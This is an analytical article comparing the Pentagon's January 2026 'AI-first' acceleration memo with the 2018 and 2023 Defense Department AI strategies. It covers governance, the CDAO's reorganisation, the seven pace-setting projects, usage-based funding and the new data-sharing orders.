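# How the Pentagon's January 2026 AI Acceleration Strategy departs from earlier Defense Department AI strategies

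## What guided the Pentagon's use of AI before January 2026?

On 9 January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, ordering the American military to become an "AI-first" warfighting force (Department of War, 2026). The Trump administration has called the Defense Department the Department of War since September 2025. The Pentagon had already published AI strategies in 2018 and 2023. Both called for speed, so we need to compare the memo with them to see what Hegseth changed.

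### What each kind of document can do

Congress has shaped much of the Pentagon's AI work through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy law it passes each year. These laws bind the secretary of defense, and only Congress can change them. For example, section 238 of the act for fiscal year 2019 required a strategic plan for moving AI into operational use, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

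Directives, which rank below statute, are the department's own standing policy. The secretary or deputy secretary issues them, and they stay in force through changes of leadership until they are revised or canceled. Revising them is slow. In August 2025 the deputy secretary gave a subordinate three months to recommend updates to the directive that charters the Pentagon's main AI office. A year later officials told GAO they were still coordinating the changes and expected to finish by April 2027.

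A memo from the secretary or deputy secretary is much quicker. It can take effect on signature, name the officials responsible and set them deadlines. But the next secretary can undo it with another memo, and no memo can override a statute. Under Hegseth's own text, the board he created to clear obstacles may waive only "non-statutory requirements". The same limit applied to earlier memos. When Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up a new AI office in December 2021, her memo aligned the department's chief data officer with it for operational purposes but kept the formal reporting line through the chief information officer. A 2019 law required that line, according to *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research staff.

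A strategy sets aims and priorities, and usually leaves the department's components, such as the military services, combatant commands and defense agencies, to decide how to meet them. The January 2026 strategy was issued as a memo from the secretary, so it includes the kind of orders and deadlines that earlier AI strategies mostly lacked, but a later secretary can easily discard it.

### The 2018 strategy and the Joint AI Center

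The Pentagon has funded AI research since the late 1950s, but its current push dates from Project Maven. On 26 April 2017 the deputy secretary created a small team to turn the enormous volume of data the military collects into usable intelligence. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (a second report under that title, from October 2026), Maven's software detects and identifies objects in imagery and video so that analysts can turn to unusual activity in near real time.

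Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan approved a classified version of the first department-wide AI strategy in June 2018, and the Pentagon released a public summary on 12 February 2019, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). In the summary's preface, the Department of Defense gave the strategy's purpose as accelerating the adoption of AI.

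The department planned mainly to build central infrastructure, a common foundation of shared data, reusable tools, standards and cloud services on which units could experiment. It reasoned that the most important uses would probably come from people at the "forward edge", far from headquarters and laboratories, who could not build that foundation alone. It also planned National Mission Initiatives, in which mixed teams would apply AI to a pressing problem that the services shared, such as disaster relief or predicting when equipment would need maintenance. Successful prototypes would then spread through the department.

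Leadership in military ethics and AI safety was one of the five parts of the approach. There the department promised to write principles for defense AI, and it did so in February 2020. It also promised to fund research into systems that are harder to hack and easier to explain, develop new testing methods, and press for military AI guidelines abroad. It cited Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, as an example of existing guidance.

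The department expected that failing to adopt AI would leave it with obsolete systems and weaker alliances. It also expected AI to bring "new forms of brittleness and error", along with unplanned effects when two or more systems interact. To address both risks, it planned to run many small experiments and let them fail early. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, read the summary as an attempt to answer complaints both that the Pentagon was too careless about AI in weapons and that it was too timid compared with its rivals.

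The department assigned the strategy to a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which it created by memo on 27 June 2018 and placed under its chief information officer. The center was to coordinate every AI project worth more than $15 million a year. Its budget grew from $89 million in fiscal year 2019 to $278.2 million in fiscal year 2021. Congress then raised the center's standing in the defense act for 2021 by making its director report directly to the deputy secretary for two years and letting it award up to $75 million in new contracts. Over the same period, the center largely stopped building its own AI tools and turned to providing other parts of the department with technical services, expertise and help with buying.

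### What GAO found missing in 2022

In March 2022 GAO published its assessment of the 2018 strategy and nine related plans, including a 2020 data strategy and the military services' own AI strategies. It graded them against ten characteristics of a comprehensive strategy, seven from its earlier work on planning and three from federal standards for internal control.

The 2018 strategy fully met four of the ten, with a clear mission, goals, and commitments to ethical values and to its workforce. It only partly met the other six. It listed risks that AI might bring but did not explain how the department would reduce or respond to them. It discussed resources in general terms, without identifying the people, technology or contracts that the plan would need.

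The nine related plans were weaker on the same points. None fully described the resources required or fully addressed risk, and five left risk out altogether. Only one fully set out activities, milestones and performance measures. Some of the explanations officials gave GAO are reasonable enough. A Navy official said the service had fielded too few AI systems to have the data for judging risk, and an official at the Joint AI Center said nobody had settled the resources when the 2018 strategy came out.

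GAO reviewed the department's planning documents, and a complete plan does not guarantee working AI. But without costs, dates or measures, it is very hard for anyone inside or outside the Pentagon to tell whether a strategy has failed. The department accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations. By August 2026 GAO had closed six of them, several based on the next strategy and its follow-up guidance. The remaining recommendation is that the department define what each of its organizations is responsible for when they work together on AI.

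### The CDAO and the 2023 strategy

By the time GAO reported, Hicks was already replacing the Joint AI Center. Her memo of 8 December 2021 created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which began operating in February 2022. According to the CDAO's own history, it grew out of the Joint AI Center, the Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer's staff and Advana, a data-analysis program from the comptroller's office. The new office reported directly to the deputy secretary and had authority over policy, research and procurement, which the Pentagon normally splits among three under secretaries.

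In November 2023 the CDAO issued the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*. It superseded both the 2018 AI strategy and the 2020 data strategy, which had set seven goals for making military data easier to find, share and trust. The department combined the two subjects because it had learned from several years of experiments how much its AI depended on the quality of its data.

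The stated aim was "decision advantage". In plain terms, commanders and managers should be able to make well-informed decisions faster than an opponent can. The department defined the term by five outcomes:

- awareness and understanding of the battlespace;
- force planning that adapts as conditions change;
- fast, precise and resilient kill chains, a kill chain being the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it;
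- supply and maintenance that hold up under pressure;
- efficient business operations.

The department illustrated what these outcomes depended on with a pyramid it called the AI Hierarchy of Needs. Good data forms the base. Above it are analytics and metrics, the models and displays that let leaders understand their own field. At the top is Responsible AI, the department's term for designing, buying, testing and using AI in line with its ethical principles, which it had spelled out in a separate plan in 2022. No layer is labeled simply "AI", so on paper at least, the department treated responsible AI as the only kind it was trying to build. Testing and evaluation was the process that supported this top layer.

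The method was "agile", a software development term for releasing a small working version, gathering feedback from users, fixing problems and releasing again. Test experts would work with developers and users in this cycle. The department expected to deploy in "hours or days, not months or years". It conceded that integrating more AI would bring new technical vulnerabilities. Since nobody could forecast them all, it proposed to manage them through continuous deployment and learning, treating speed as a way to reduce risk.

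In January 2026, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He treated speed and safety as a trade-off and favored speed, whereas the department in 2023 had mostly denied that there was a trade-off.

The department's six goals in 2023 also included removing policy barriers, but data and AI leaders from across the Pentagon were to agree on which rules to revise, and the reforms were to uphold lawful and ethical behavior, privacy and civil liberties. For software, the department followed what it called "adopt-buy-create," which meant using a tool that some part of the department already had, buying a commercial one if there was none, and building only what the market couldn't supply.

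The strategy's implementation requirements were light. Each component had 60 days to name an office responsible for the strategy, and could then tailor the work to its own assessment of how mature its data was. A council of senior officials would coordinate the work, and the CDAO would review the strategy every year. The department postponed performance measures until the CDAO and the components could agree on them, and the CDAO issued guidance on the process in March 2024. The strategy named no individual responsible for achieving its goal of deploying in "hours or days" and set no deadline for doing so.

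### Replicator and the first generative AI efforts

Hicks did set a numerical target and a deadline for one project, Replicator, which the Pentagon unveiled on 28 August 2023. It aimed to field thousands of uncrewed, autonomous systems by August 2025. They were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could afford to lose them, and Hicks wanted them to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The systems that the Pentagon publicly disclosed included small drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before striking. It also picked seven companies to write software for autonomy and for command and control.

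According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the department asked to shift $300 million from its 2023 budget to Replicator, secured $200 million for 2024 and requested another $500 million for 2025.

The Pentagon did not meet the goal by the deadline. Current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the military had received hundreds of systems. The Washington Times (2025) reported a similar figure and said the exact number is classified. The size of the shortfall is therefore uncertain, but no account puts deliveries near the target. By November 2025, the Pentagon had moved the whole portfolio to a new group under US Special Operations Command.

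Replicator had a senior sponsor and a public deadline and still fell short, so a lack of declared urgency can't have been the main problem. In October 2023, two months into the program, the military analyst Bill Greenwalt told Congress that the Pentagon's acquisition system could meet such a timeline only in very limited circumstances, and then only outside the normal rules. One missed target doesn't prove him right, and some companies complained of a different problem, a disorganized and confusing approach to buying. But a view similar to Greenwalt's, that the rules themselves slow the military down, recurs throughout the January memo.

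Also in August 2023, Hicks set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO to work out how the department should use large language models, the generative AI systems behind chatbots. The first of its five objectives was to accelerate promising projects. The CDAO published the task force's findings in December 2024 in the *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), which it presented as a response to President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI.

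The task force found many possible uses for AI and many pilot projects, but most of the pilots would struggle to grow. Models produced false information, their reasoning was hard to explain, and methods for testing them were limited, so the task force wanted leaders to deploy them only where they suited the job. Even the most advanced pilots lacked enough computing power. The Pentagon also created obstacles itself by buying software through procedures designed for hardware and by approving systems for military networks too slowly to keep up with the technology.

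That last process ends in an authorization to operate (ATO), the formal security approval a system needs before it may run on a military network. The task force wanted parts of the department to be able to accept one another's ATOs, and it wanted provisional approvals for language models across the main cloud providers. It wanted the department to be able to license frontier models, the most capable ones on the market. It urged wider access to NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, the military's own experimental chatbots, partly so that staff would stop putting sensitive questions to commercial services. At the same time, it asked for test teams inside the pilots and plain-language guidance on what the models could and couldn't do.

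Thirteen months before Hegseth signed his memo, the CDAO had identified slow approvals and ill-suited procurement as obstacles to AI. The use of outdated models, which Hegseth complained about, was also an older problem. Microsoft once needed 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available in its cloud for top-secret government work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Part of the remedy was also under way before January. In 2025 the CDAO launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives military, civilian and contract staff access to generative AI tools, and Hegseth later made it one of the seven flagship projects in his memo.

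### The CDAO's move in August 2025

On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to him, under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, effective immediately. A defense official told Breaking Defense that the change would add no layers of review and would connect AI research to its use in the field (*Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'*, 2025). A former official saw a possible benefit if the move meant that AI was becoming a normal part of the Pentagon's business, but thought a research office was an odd home for something the military needed to spread quickly.

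Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who had led both Project Maven and the Joint AI Center (not to be confused with Patrick Shanahan), said more bluntly that the move signaled to the force that AI was not a priority. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, thought it could work only if the services had already adopted AI widely enough not to need a powerful central office, and he suspected that they had not.

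The closest precedent supports critics of the CDAO's move. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, also once reported to the research and engineering chief, and senior officials reportedly said that the arrangement had "impeded its influence". In the defense act for 2024, Congress required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary. The Congressional Research Service, which called the CDAO's move "an effective demotion", noted that Congress could do the same for that office. The comparison is imperfect because the unit never had the CDAO's authority over department-wide policy.

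Within a week of Feinberg's order, the CDAO (2025) announced that the department was seeking to become "an AI-first enterprise", almost five months before Hegseth used the phrase in his memo. Feinberg had also given Michael 60 days to deliver a comprehensive new AI strategy in line with President Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan. That deadline fell in mid-October 2025, almost three months before Hegseth signed the January memo.

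## What does the January 2026 memo order, and how would it run AI differently?

The Pentagon published Hegseth's memo on 12 January 2026, three days after he signed it. The same day he gave a speech at Starbase, the town and rocket factory that SpaceX built in Texas. The Department of War's accompanying press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, gave the memo a different name, the AI Acceleration Strategy.

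In the first half of the memo, Hegseth sets up seven projects and gives orders on computing power, data and hiring. In the second half, he lists his "acceleration expectations", each with an instruction to a particular office and some with a deadline. A separate classified annex covers other "special initiatives" he wants to speed up, so the six public pages don't describe the whole program.

On the last page, Hegseth explains that to be "AI-first", staff should ask how they would have designed a process or tactic if today's AI had existed at the time, and then rebuild it that way rather than just add AI to existing work. According to the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he told the audience at Starbase that the military would not win by sprinkling AI onto old tactics "like digital pixie dust".

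Hegseth signed two companion memos on 9 January. One splits up Advana, the department's data-analysis platform. The other, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (Department of War, 2026), has more effect on who runs AI. It makes Under Secretary Emil Michael the Pentagon's only chief technology officer and replaces three coordinating bodies with a single "Action Group" that he chairs. Michael must review the CDAO and five other innovation organizations within 180 days, and every year after that, to check that each one "earns its place".

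### The seven pace-setting projects

Hegseth calls these "pace-setting projects" because he wants them to show the rest of the department how fast it should work. He also expects them to produce the infrastructure, data, models, policies and talent that all military AI depends on. The CDAO must share these with the whole department in real time. The 2018 plan was to build this foundation centrally, but Hegseth expects much of it to come from the projects.

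Three of the projects are about fighting. Swarm Forge is a competition that brings elite military units and technology companies together to find new ways of fighting with AI, and against enemies who have it, then test them and expand the ones that work. Despite the name, the description doesn't mention drones. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* offered one guess, that AI might coordinate defenses against incoming missiles and drone swarms faster than people can. The CDAO has since picked 25 companies for a Swarm Forge event called Crucible 2, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*.

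Agent Network is about AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They are meant to help commanders manage battles and make decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". That could include both an agent that drafts a supply plan and one that matches weapons to targets. Hegseth does not specify which steps an agent could take without a person's approval.

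Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up the development of AI-based simulations. Its name comes from *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel whose hero trains for war in simulated battles. The memo mentions "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops" without explaining them. Presumably, software developers and units in the field would learn from the simulations, and their experience would be used to improve them.

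The two intelligence projects are harder to interpret. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence, meaning information about foreign weapons and equipment, "into weapons in hours not years". Nobody can design and build a new missile in hours, but Breaking Defense suggested a more realistic reading, in which the military quickly updates the software and data files of its existing weapons when analysts discover a new enemy technology.

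Project Grant is meant to change deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". This could mean using AI to predict how an adversary would react to a movement of forces, then checking the prediction against what the adversary does. It could also mean something quite different, because the memo does not identify the adversary, the kind of pressure or the results to be interpreted.

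The last two projects serve the whole workforce. GenAI.mil, the website for generative AI tools, was already running with Google's Gemini when Hegseth signed the memo, and he announced at Starbase that xAI's Grok would join it. At that point the department had cleared the site's models only for sensitive but unclassified data. Hegseth wants all three million military and civilian personnel to have leading models "at all classification levels". Enterprise Agents is to produce a "playbook" for building and deploying AI agents securely in office work.

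Hegseth promised "measurable outcomes" from the projects, but the public memo gives no budget and sets only one numerical target, for the number of people GenAI.mil should reach. Some of the detail may be secret, but months later the CDAO's website still described the projects in almost exactly the memo's words.

The memo shows signs of haste elsewhere too. Hegseth gives autonomy, advanced manufacturing and "C-C5ISRT" (roughly, disrupting an enemy's command, surveillance and targeting systems) as examples of the department's six Critical Technology Areas, but none of those names is on the official list. The Department of War's *Senior Officials Announced for the War Department's Six CTAs* lists applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics, quantum and battlefield information dominance, directed energy, and hypersonics.

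### How Hegseth wants the work managed

The memo is much more precise about management. Each project gets a single leader, who works with a sponsoring organization and must demonstrate progress every month to Deputy Secretary Feinberg and to Michael. The people meant to take over the product must give a first demonstration of it within six months, by 9 July 2026.

The CDAO must devise measures of how quickly each project deploys its tools and how long its operating cycles take. The memo sets no deadline, but in his speech Hegseth gave the office 30 days and said the measures would become benchmarks for programs across the department.

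The memo gave each military department, combatant command, defense agency and field activity 30 days to choose at least three projects of its own to "fast-follow" the seven. The CDAO tracks these projects, ranks them "by speed and impact" and reports on them monthly, again to Feinberg and Michael.

Hegseth also wants AI in military planning and exercises. Each service chief and combatant commander had 30 days to appoint an AI Integration Lead, who is responsible for developing AI tools and ways of fighting in tandem. A senior official on the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers, monitors the services' work and reports to Hegseth every quarter. If an exercise or experiment doesn't "meaningfully" include AI and autonomous systems, the Pentagon's director of cost assessment and program evaluation reviews its funding.

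The memo would run AI very differently from the 2023 strategy, under which the Department of Defense relied on agreement. The department's main forum was the CDAO Council, made up of deputies or vice chiefs from the under secretaries' offices, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the military departments.

| | 2023 strategy | January 2026 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The CDAO Council builds consensus and sends some issues to the deputy secretary's committees | Hegseth gives orders; Michael and Feinberg deal with obstacles |
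| Responsibility | Each component names an office, or several | Each project has one leader |
| Review | The CDAO reviews the strategy once a year | Project leaders demonstrate progress every month |
| Components' work | They tailor it to their own assessment of their data | They choose at least three follow-on projects in 30 days |
| Measures | The CDAO and components agree on them | The CDAO sets them |
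| Funding | Components argue for investment | Usage and mission impact are the main basis |

The department chose consensus in 2023 because its components differed greatly in how well they managed their data, and their systems depended on one another in complicated ways. An order from the top doesn't remove those differences. A command with poor data can name three projects within 30 days as easily as one with good data, but will probably find them harder to carry out.

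The 2023 approach made it easy to delay, since no one had to show a working product by a set date. Hegseth complained at Starbase about committees that "coordinated but never decided". Monthly demonstrations should at least let senior leaders see which projects have stalled.

They also give Feinberg, the deputy secretary, a regular view of the CDAO's work again, which he had lost when he moved the office under Michael in August 2025. Plumb (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, had warned that the move could put Trump's plans for AI dominance at risk. Feinberg now sees the results every month, but a great deal depends on Michael, the under secretary who supervises the office, runs the board that clears obstacles and is the first to hear disputes over data.

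Jack Shanahan, who had criticized that move, told Breaking Defense that he liked the reasons for bringing the innovation offices together. But he saw the boundaries between the chief technology officer and the organizations beneath him, including the CDAO, becoming less clear, and expected friction. Mike Groen, his successor at the Joint AI Center, agreed and looked forward to the day the Pentagon would "stop writing org charts and start writing code".

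The rule of one accountable leader per project is useful inside the Pentagon even if outsiders don't know the leaders' names, but it helps Congress and companies less. The memo doesn't name the project leaders, and neither did the CDAO's leadership page. That page listed deputies for the warfighting, intelligence and enterprise areas and described Andrew Mapes, the acting principal deputy, as overseeing all the projects. By late November 2026, after the CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office, the page no longer listed the area deputies, only Mapes and the office's head, Cameron Stanley, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

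### Should usage decide funding?

Hegseth wants "robust competition by small teams", which he sees as the reason American AI companies lead the world. To imitate a market inside the Pentagon, he told the CDAO to measure how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect missions. Decisions about which systems to fund or retire are to depend "principally" on these measures.

There are good reasons to judge AI tools by how much people use them. Soldiers and office staff usually know quickly whether a tool helps them, and a tool that nobody opens probably shouldn't keep its budget. Usage figures are easy to collect, quickly available and fairly hard for a program manager to explain away. Earlier AI plans mostly lacked full performance measures or postponed them, so having some and tying funding to them is an improvement.

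But usage is a weaker guide to value in the military than in a market, because military staff don't spend their own money and can't go elsewhere. Commanders who know that their superiors count AI use can raise it by telling people to log in. Usage also favors general tools over specialized ones. A chatbot for three million people will have more users than a program for a few dozen submarine analysts, however valuable the program is. Some of the most important military systems, such as defenses against a large missile attack, may see little real use until a war begins. A count of prompts also doesn't distinguish correct answers from false ones, which Task Force Lima had warned about.

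Hegseth also asked for a measure of mission impact, which is the obvious remedy, but he did not define it, and it is much harder to assess than usage. To know whether an AI tool improved a plan, someone has to compare the plan's quality with that of the plan staff would have produced without the tool.

By May 2026, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil and had entered tens of millions of prompts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026). Reaching over 40% of the intended users within about five months is impressive, but the average user entered only about 15 to 75 prompts in that time, and so was not relying on the site heavily.

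As evidence of the benefits, a Pentagon official gave the newspaper "numerous anecdotes". In the most striking one, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write operations orders for the military's Southern Command area in about six weeks, a job that usually takes nine to 12 months. This is the kind of impact Hegseth wants if the orders were as good as the old ones, but the official gave no information about their quality.

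The funding review for exercises creates a similar incentive. It could push reluctant commanders to try tools they would otherwise ignore, and they may well find good uses for them. It could also lead them to add a token AI system to an exercise to protect its budget. The effect would be worse if reviewers applied the rule to exercises in which troops practice fighting after an enemy has jammed their networks or disabled their software, since those exercises may leave AI out on purpose. The results will depend largely on how reviewers interpret "meaningfully" and on the criteria for good AI experiments that Hegseth told the CDAO to write.

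### What Hegseth kept from 2023

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) said that the new strategy had much in common with the 2023 one but offered "far more specific pathways" for adopting AI. The orders and deadlines do seem more specific. But the descriptions of what Project Grant and Open Arsenal would ultimately give the military are no more specific than the outcomes the department listed in 2023.

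The 2023 and 2026 strategies both rely on commercial technology. The 2023 "adopt-buy-create" rule already favored buying over building, and the department signed contracts with frontier AI companies in July 2025 (CDAO, 2025), six months before the memo. Hegseth's main addition is urgency, including a rule that the military should get the newest models within 30 days of their public release.

The memo also keeps the department's earlier support for open architectures, which are designs with published connection points that let the owner replace one part without rebuilding the whole system or returning to the original supplier. In 2023 the department favored open standards and wanted to avoid depending on single vendors. Hegseth orders program managers to enforce the principle when they buy AI. Suppliers must document their interfaces well enough for another company to connect its product without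 help from the prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract.

This stricter requirement could make competition much easier, since the Pentagon could replace AI models as better ones appear. It also burdens suppliers. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, advised them to identify which technical data they can share and which trade secrets they need to protect.

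Experiments with users were central to the 2023 strategy's agile method, and Hegseth also wants to put tools "in operators' hands" and get feedback within days. The main difference is that the 2023 strategy included testers in the feedback loop, while Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers".

In 2023, the Department of Defense planned to focus on retraining its current employees, while still using its existing powers to hire and retain specialists flexibly. It admitted that its poor digital infrastructure made it hard to recruit from the best private companies. In the January 2026 memo, Hegseth puts recruitment first. He orders the whole department to use special hiring and pay powers for AI jobs, along with new programs from the government's personnel office, such as the Tech Force, which he said would bring in people from industry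 and universities.

Each component had 60 days to submit a plan for hiring and developing AI staff, and the under secretary for personnel then had 30 days to approve, reject or change it. Hegseth's choice of Stanley to lead the CDAO fits this approach, since Stanley had worked at Amazon Web Services and had earlier led Project Maven. Hegseth told the Starbase audience that others on the new team came from companies such as Databricks, Palantir and Meta.

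The memo shares a weakness that GAO found in the 2018 strategy. Hegseth names sources of money, including existing programs, Trump's 2025 tax and spending law (the One Big Beautiful Bill) and a reserve of withheld funds called the Joint Acceleration Reserve. But he doesn't estimate what the seven projects will cost or how much each source will provide.

### Is the 2023 strategy still in force?

The 2023 strategy expressly replaced its predecessors. Hegseth's memo contains no such statement and doesn't mention the 2023 strategy. He told the CDAO to make sure that "all existing AI policy guidance" agrees with his directives, which implies that older guidance remains in effect, with any necessary changes. Neither the AI memo nor the innovation memo abolishes the CDAO Council. However, Hegseth did abolish three other bodies, and one of them, the Defense Innovation Steering Group, appears to be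 a committee that used to receive the council's recommendations.

The Department of the Air Force (2026) cited both the 2023 strategy and the January memo as sources of authority for its own AI strategy, which the Pentagon cleared for publication on 17 April 2026. It took from Hegseth the goal of an "AI-first force", a preference for vendors that allow any lawful use of their models, and a promise to prioritize work that supports the pace-setting projects. It kept the seven data goals that the Pentagon had set in 2020 and carried into the 2023 strategy, as well as a decentralized approach in which the people responsible for each subject look after their own data.

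Hegseth's January orders and the 2023 strategy are mostly compatible. Where they conflict, Hegseth's orders presumably prevail, because they are newer and come from the secretary, while the 2023 strategy carried the deputy secretary's foreword. The uncertain cases are the 2023 commitments that Hegseth neither repeated nor canceled, such as the annual review and the promise of transparent procedures to protect privacy and civil liberties. Officials who want to keep these commitments can point out that nobody has withdrawn the 2023 strategy, but the January memo doesn't require them.

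## How does the memo change access to the military's data?

Hegseth built the January memo's data orders around existing rules. He tells every component to follow the "DoD Data Decrees", five rules that Deputy Secretary Hicks issued in May 2021, and gives the CDAO new powers to enforce them.

### Why scattered data limits military AI

An AI model that predicts engine failures learns from records of past failures. The Army's Black Hawk and the Navy's Seahawk helicopters use versions of the same engine. But if the two services keep their maintenance records in separate databases, with different formats and part names, a developer may be able to train the model on only one service's records. AI agents also need current information while they work. For example, an agent planning a resupply can't account for fuel stocks listed in a database it can't access.

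The problem was severe in places, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Building a DoD Data Economy* (2024). The board, a panel of outside advisers, spoke to almost 100 data leaders across the department. It learned that the US Postal Service was sometimes the fastest and most reliable way to send a large dataset, and that staff still combined data from different networks by copying it onto hard drives or DVDs. A naval architect said most results of ship-model tests done before the 1990s existed only on paper, in inaccessible archives. These are anecdotes, mostly from anonymous staff, so we can't tell from them how common such cases were.

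The board also described obstacles that were not technical, including an institutional bias toward "data hoarding" and contracts that gave the department too few rights to data from systems it had paid for. Offices have a reason to hoard, since one that shares its data may be blamed for a leak and gets little credit if someone else uses the data well. In his Starbase speech, Hegseth complained that too much data was "stranded" and called hoarding a national security risk, Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

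### The goals of 2020 and the decrees of 2021

The Pentagon published data-sharing strategies in 2003 and 2007. Deputy Secretary David Norquist then set seven goals in the September 2020 *DoD Data Strategy*. Users should be able to find data (visible), retrieve it (accessible), recognize what it describes (understandable) and connect related records (linked). They should also be able to rely on it (trustworthy), exchange it between systems in a common form (interoperable) and know that it is safe from unauthorized use or tampering (secure).

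Norquist wanted staff to replace the idea of a "need to know" with a "responsibility to provide". They were to share data by default, and restrict it only where security, privacy or ethical concerns were involved and law or department-wide policy required the restriction. Each component was to write its own plan for making this change.

Hicks reduced the policy to five short orders in the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021):

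1. Share data, and the rights to use it, as widely as possible, because all of it belongs to the whole department.
2. List data in the department's federated catalog, along with common specifications for connecting to it.
3. Use automated interfaces that outside systems can reach and machines can read, built on industry standards that no single company owns.
4. Store data so that it doesn't depend on particular hardware or software.
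5. Follow the best industry practice for controlling access and for encrypting, monitoring and protecting data.

A federated catalog connects the lists that separate organizations keep, so that users can search them together while the data stays where it is.

Hicks gave the chief data officer access to all of the department's data. But when one component refused to share with another, the officer could only "facilitate the adjudication" of the dispute, and she set no deadline for settling it. By January 2024, the Defense Innovation Board had found that her decrees sped up the centralization of data management but that components had struggled to apply them widely. The board blamed this struggle on unfocused implementation.

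### Data owners and quality in 2023

In its 2023 strategy, the Department of Defense kept the seven goals and put more emphasis on data quality. It planned a decentralized network in which the people responsible for each subject would manage their data as a "product", designed and maintained for its users. An office that owned data on spare parts, for example, would describe it clearly, control access to it and correct errors. An appendix listed seven qualities for owners to check: accuracy, completeness, conformity with standards, consistency, uniqueness (no duplicate records), integrity and timeliness.

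This makes sense because the people who collect data usually know best what it means and where it is wrong. But it also makes it easy for them to refuse to share it. The CDAO relied mainly on persuasion, and in early 2024 it issued a memo that only "encourages" components to look at ways of opening audited, read-only access to shared data platforms (Garrett, 2024, *Enhancing enterprise data access and availability*). In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that delays in issuing key documents had left the rest of the department unclear about the CDAO's responsibilities for data.

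That month, Hicks approved one of the missing documents, the office's charter, *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (Department of Defense, 2024). The charter made the CDAO the department's chief data officer and gave it the job of finding, accessing and sharing data for AI. It delegated the secretary's authority to the CDAO in broad terms but didn't specifically mention a power to order one component to give data to another. It left the CDAO Council to resolve disagreements about how the department uses data.

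### What Hegseth ordered

The Department of War memo is more forceful. It contains four main orders on data:

- The military departments and other components must keep federated catalogs of their data, system interfaces and means of access, at all classification levels. They had 30 days, until 8 February 2026, to deliver their current catalogs to the CDAO.
- The under secretary for intelligence and security must give intelligence data "parallel treatment" and set up ways to use it within the same 30 days.
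- The CDAO may direct the release of any department data to "cleared users with valid purpose", consistent with security guidelines.
- A component that denies a CDAO request for data must justify this to Under Secretary Michael within seven days. Michael then either fixes the problem or escalates it to Deputy Secretary Feinberg.

Hegseth's 30-day deadline gives the services enough time to hand over a data catalog, but not to create a good one. In its April data strategy, the Department of the Air Force (2026) said that poor labeling and cataloging had made most of its data "undiscoverable and inaccessible", and that it had no self-service catalog for the whole organization. A service in that position could meet the deadline with a catalog that leaves out most of its data.

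The power over intelligence data may also be narrower than "any" suggests. The Air Force excluded some intelligence data from its own strategy because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence governs it under a separate law, and Hegseth can't change that law with a memo.

### A refused request, before and after

Suppose a Navy team is building a model that predicts helicopter engine failures and asks for the Army's maintenance records. The Army office that holds them refuses because the records could reveal how many Army helicopters are ready to fly.

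Before January 2026, the team could complain to the CDAO, which could look at the records itself and try to broker an agreement. If the Army still refused, the dispute could go to the CDAO Council, where the Army had a seat, and perhaps from there to one of the deputy secretary's committees. The deputy secretary could always order the release, but someone had to bring the dispute to that level. The process had no deadline, so the Army office could keep withholding the records by delaying.

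Under the new rules, the Navy team persuades the CDAO to request the records. If the Army refuses on 2 March, it has until 9 March to justify its refusal to Michael, who can settle the matter or take it to Feinberg. Instead of requesting the records, the CDAO could direct the Army to release them, as long as the team has the right clearances and a valid purpose and the release follows security guidelines.

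Components can still stall. The seven-day limit applies to the Army's explanation, and neither Michael nor Feinberg has a deadline for deciding. The limit starts when a request is denied, so an office that answers neither yes nor no might avoid it. The rule covers only the CDAO's own requests, so a small team first has to get that office to make the request. Hegseth doesn't define a "valid purpose" or explain whether a component may contest a direct order to release data. Releasing data promptly also won't make the Army's part names match the Navy's.

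Michael's role is also awkward because he oversees the office that requests the data and is the first to judge a refusal. That should produce quick decisions, but it gives him a reason to favor release. The memo also lets him decide whether Feinberg hears the case, though an Army secretary who objected strongly enough could presumably go to Feinberg or Hegseth anyway.

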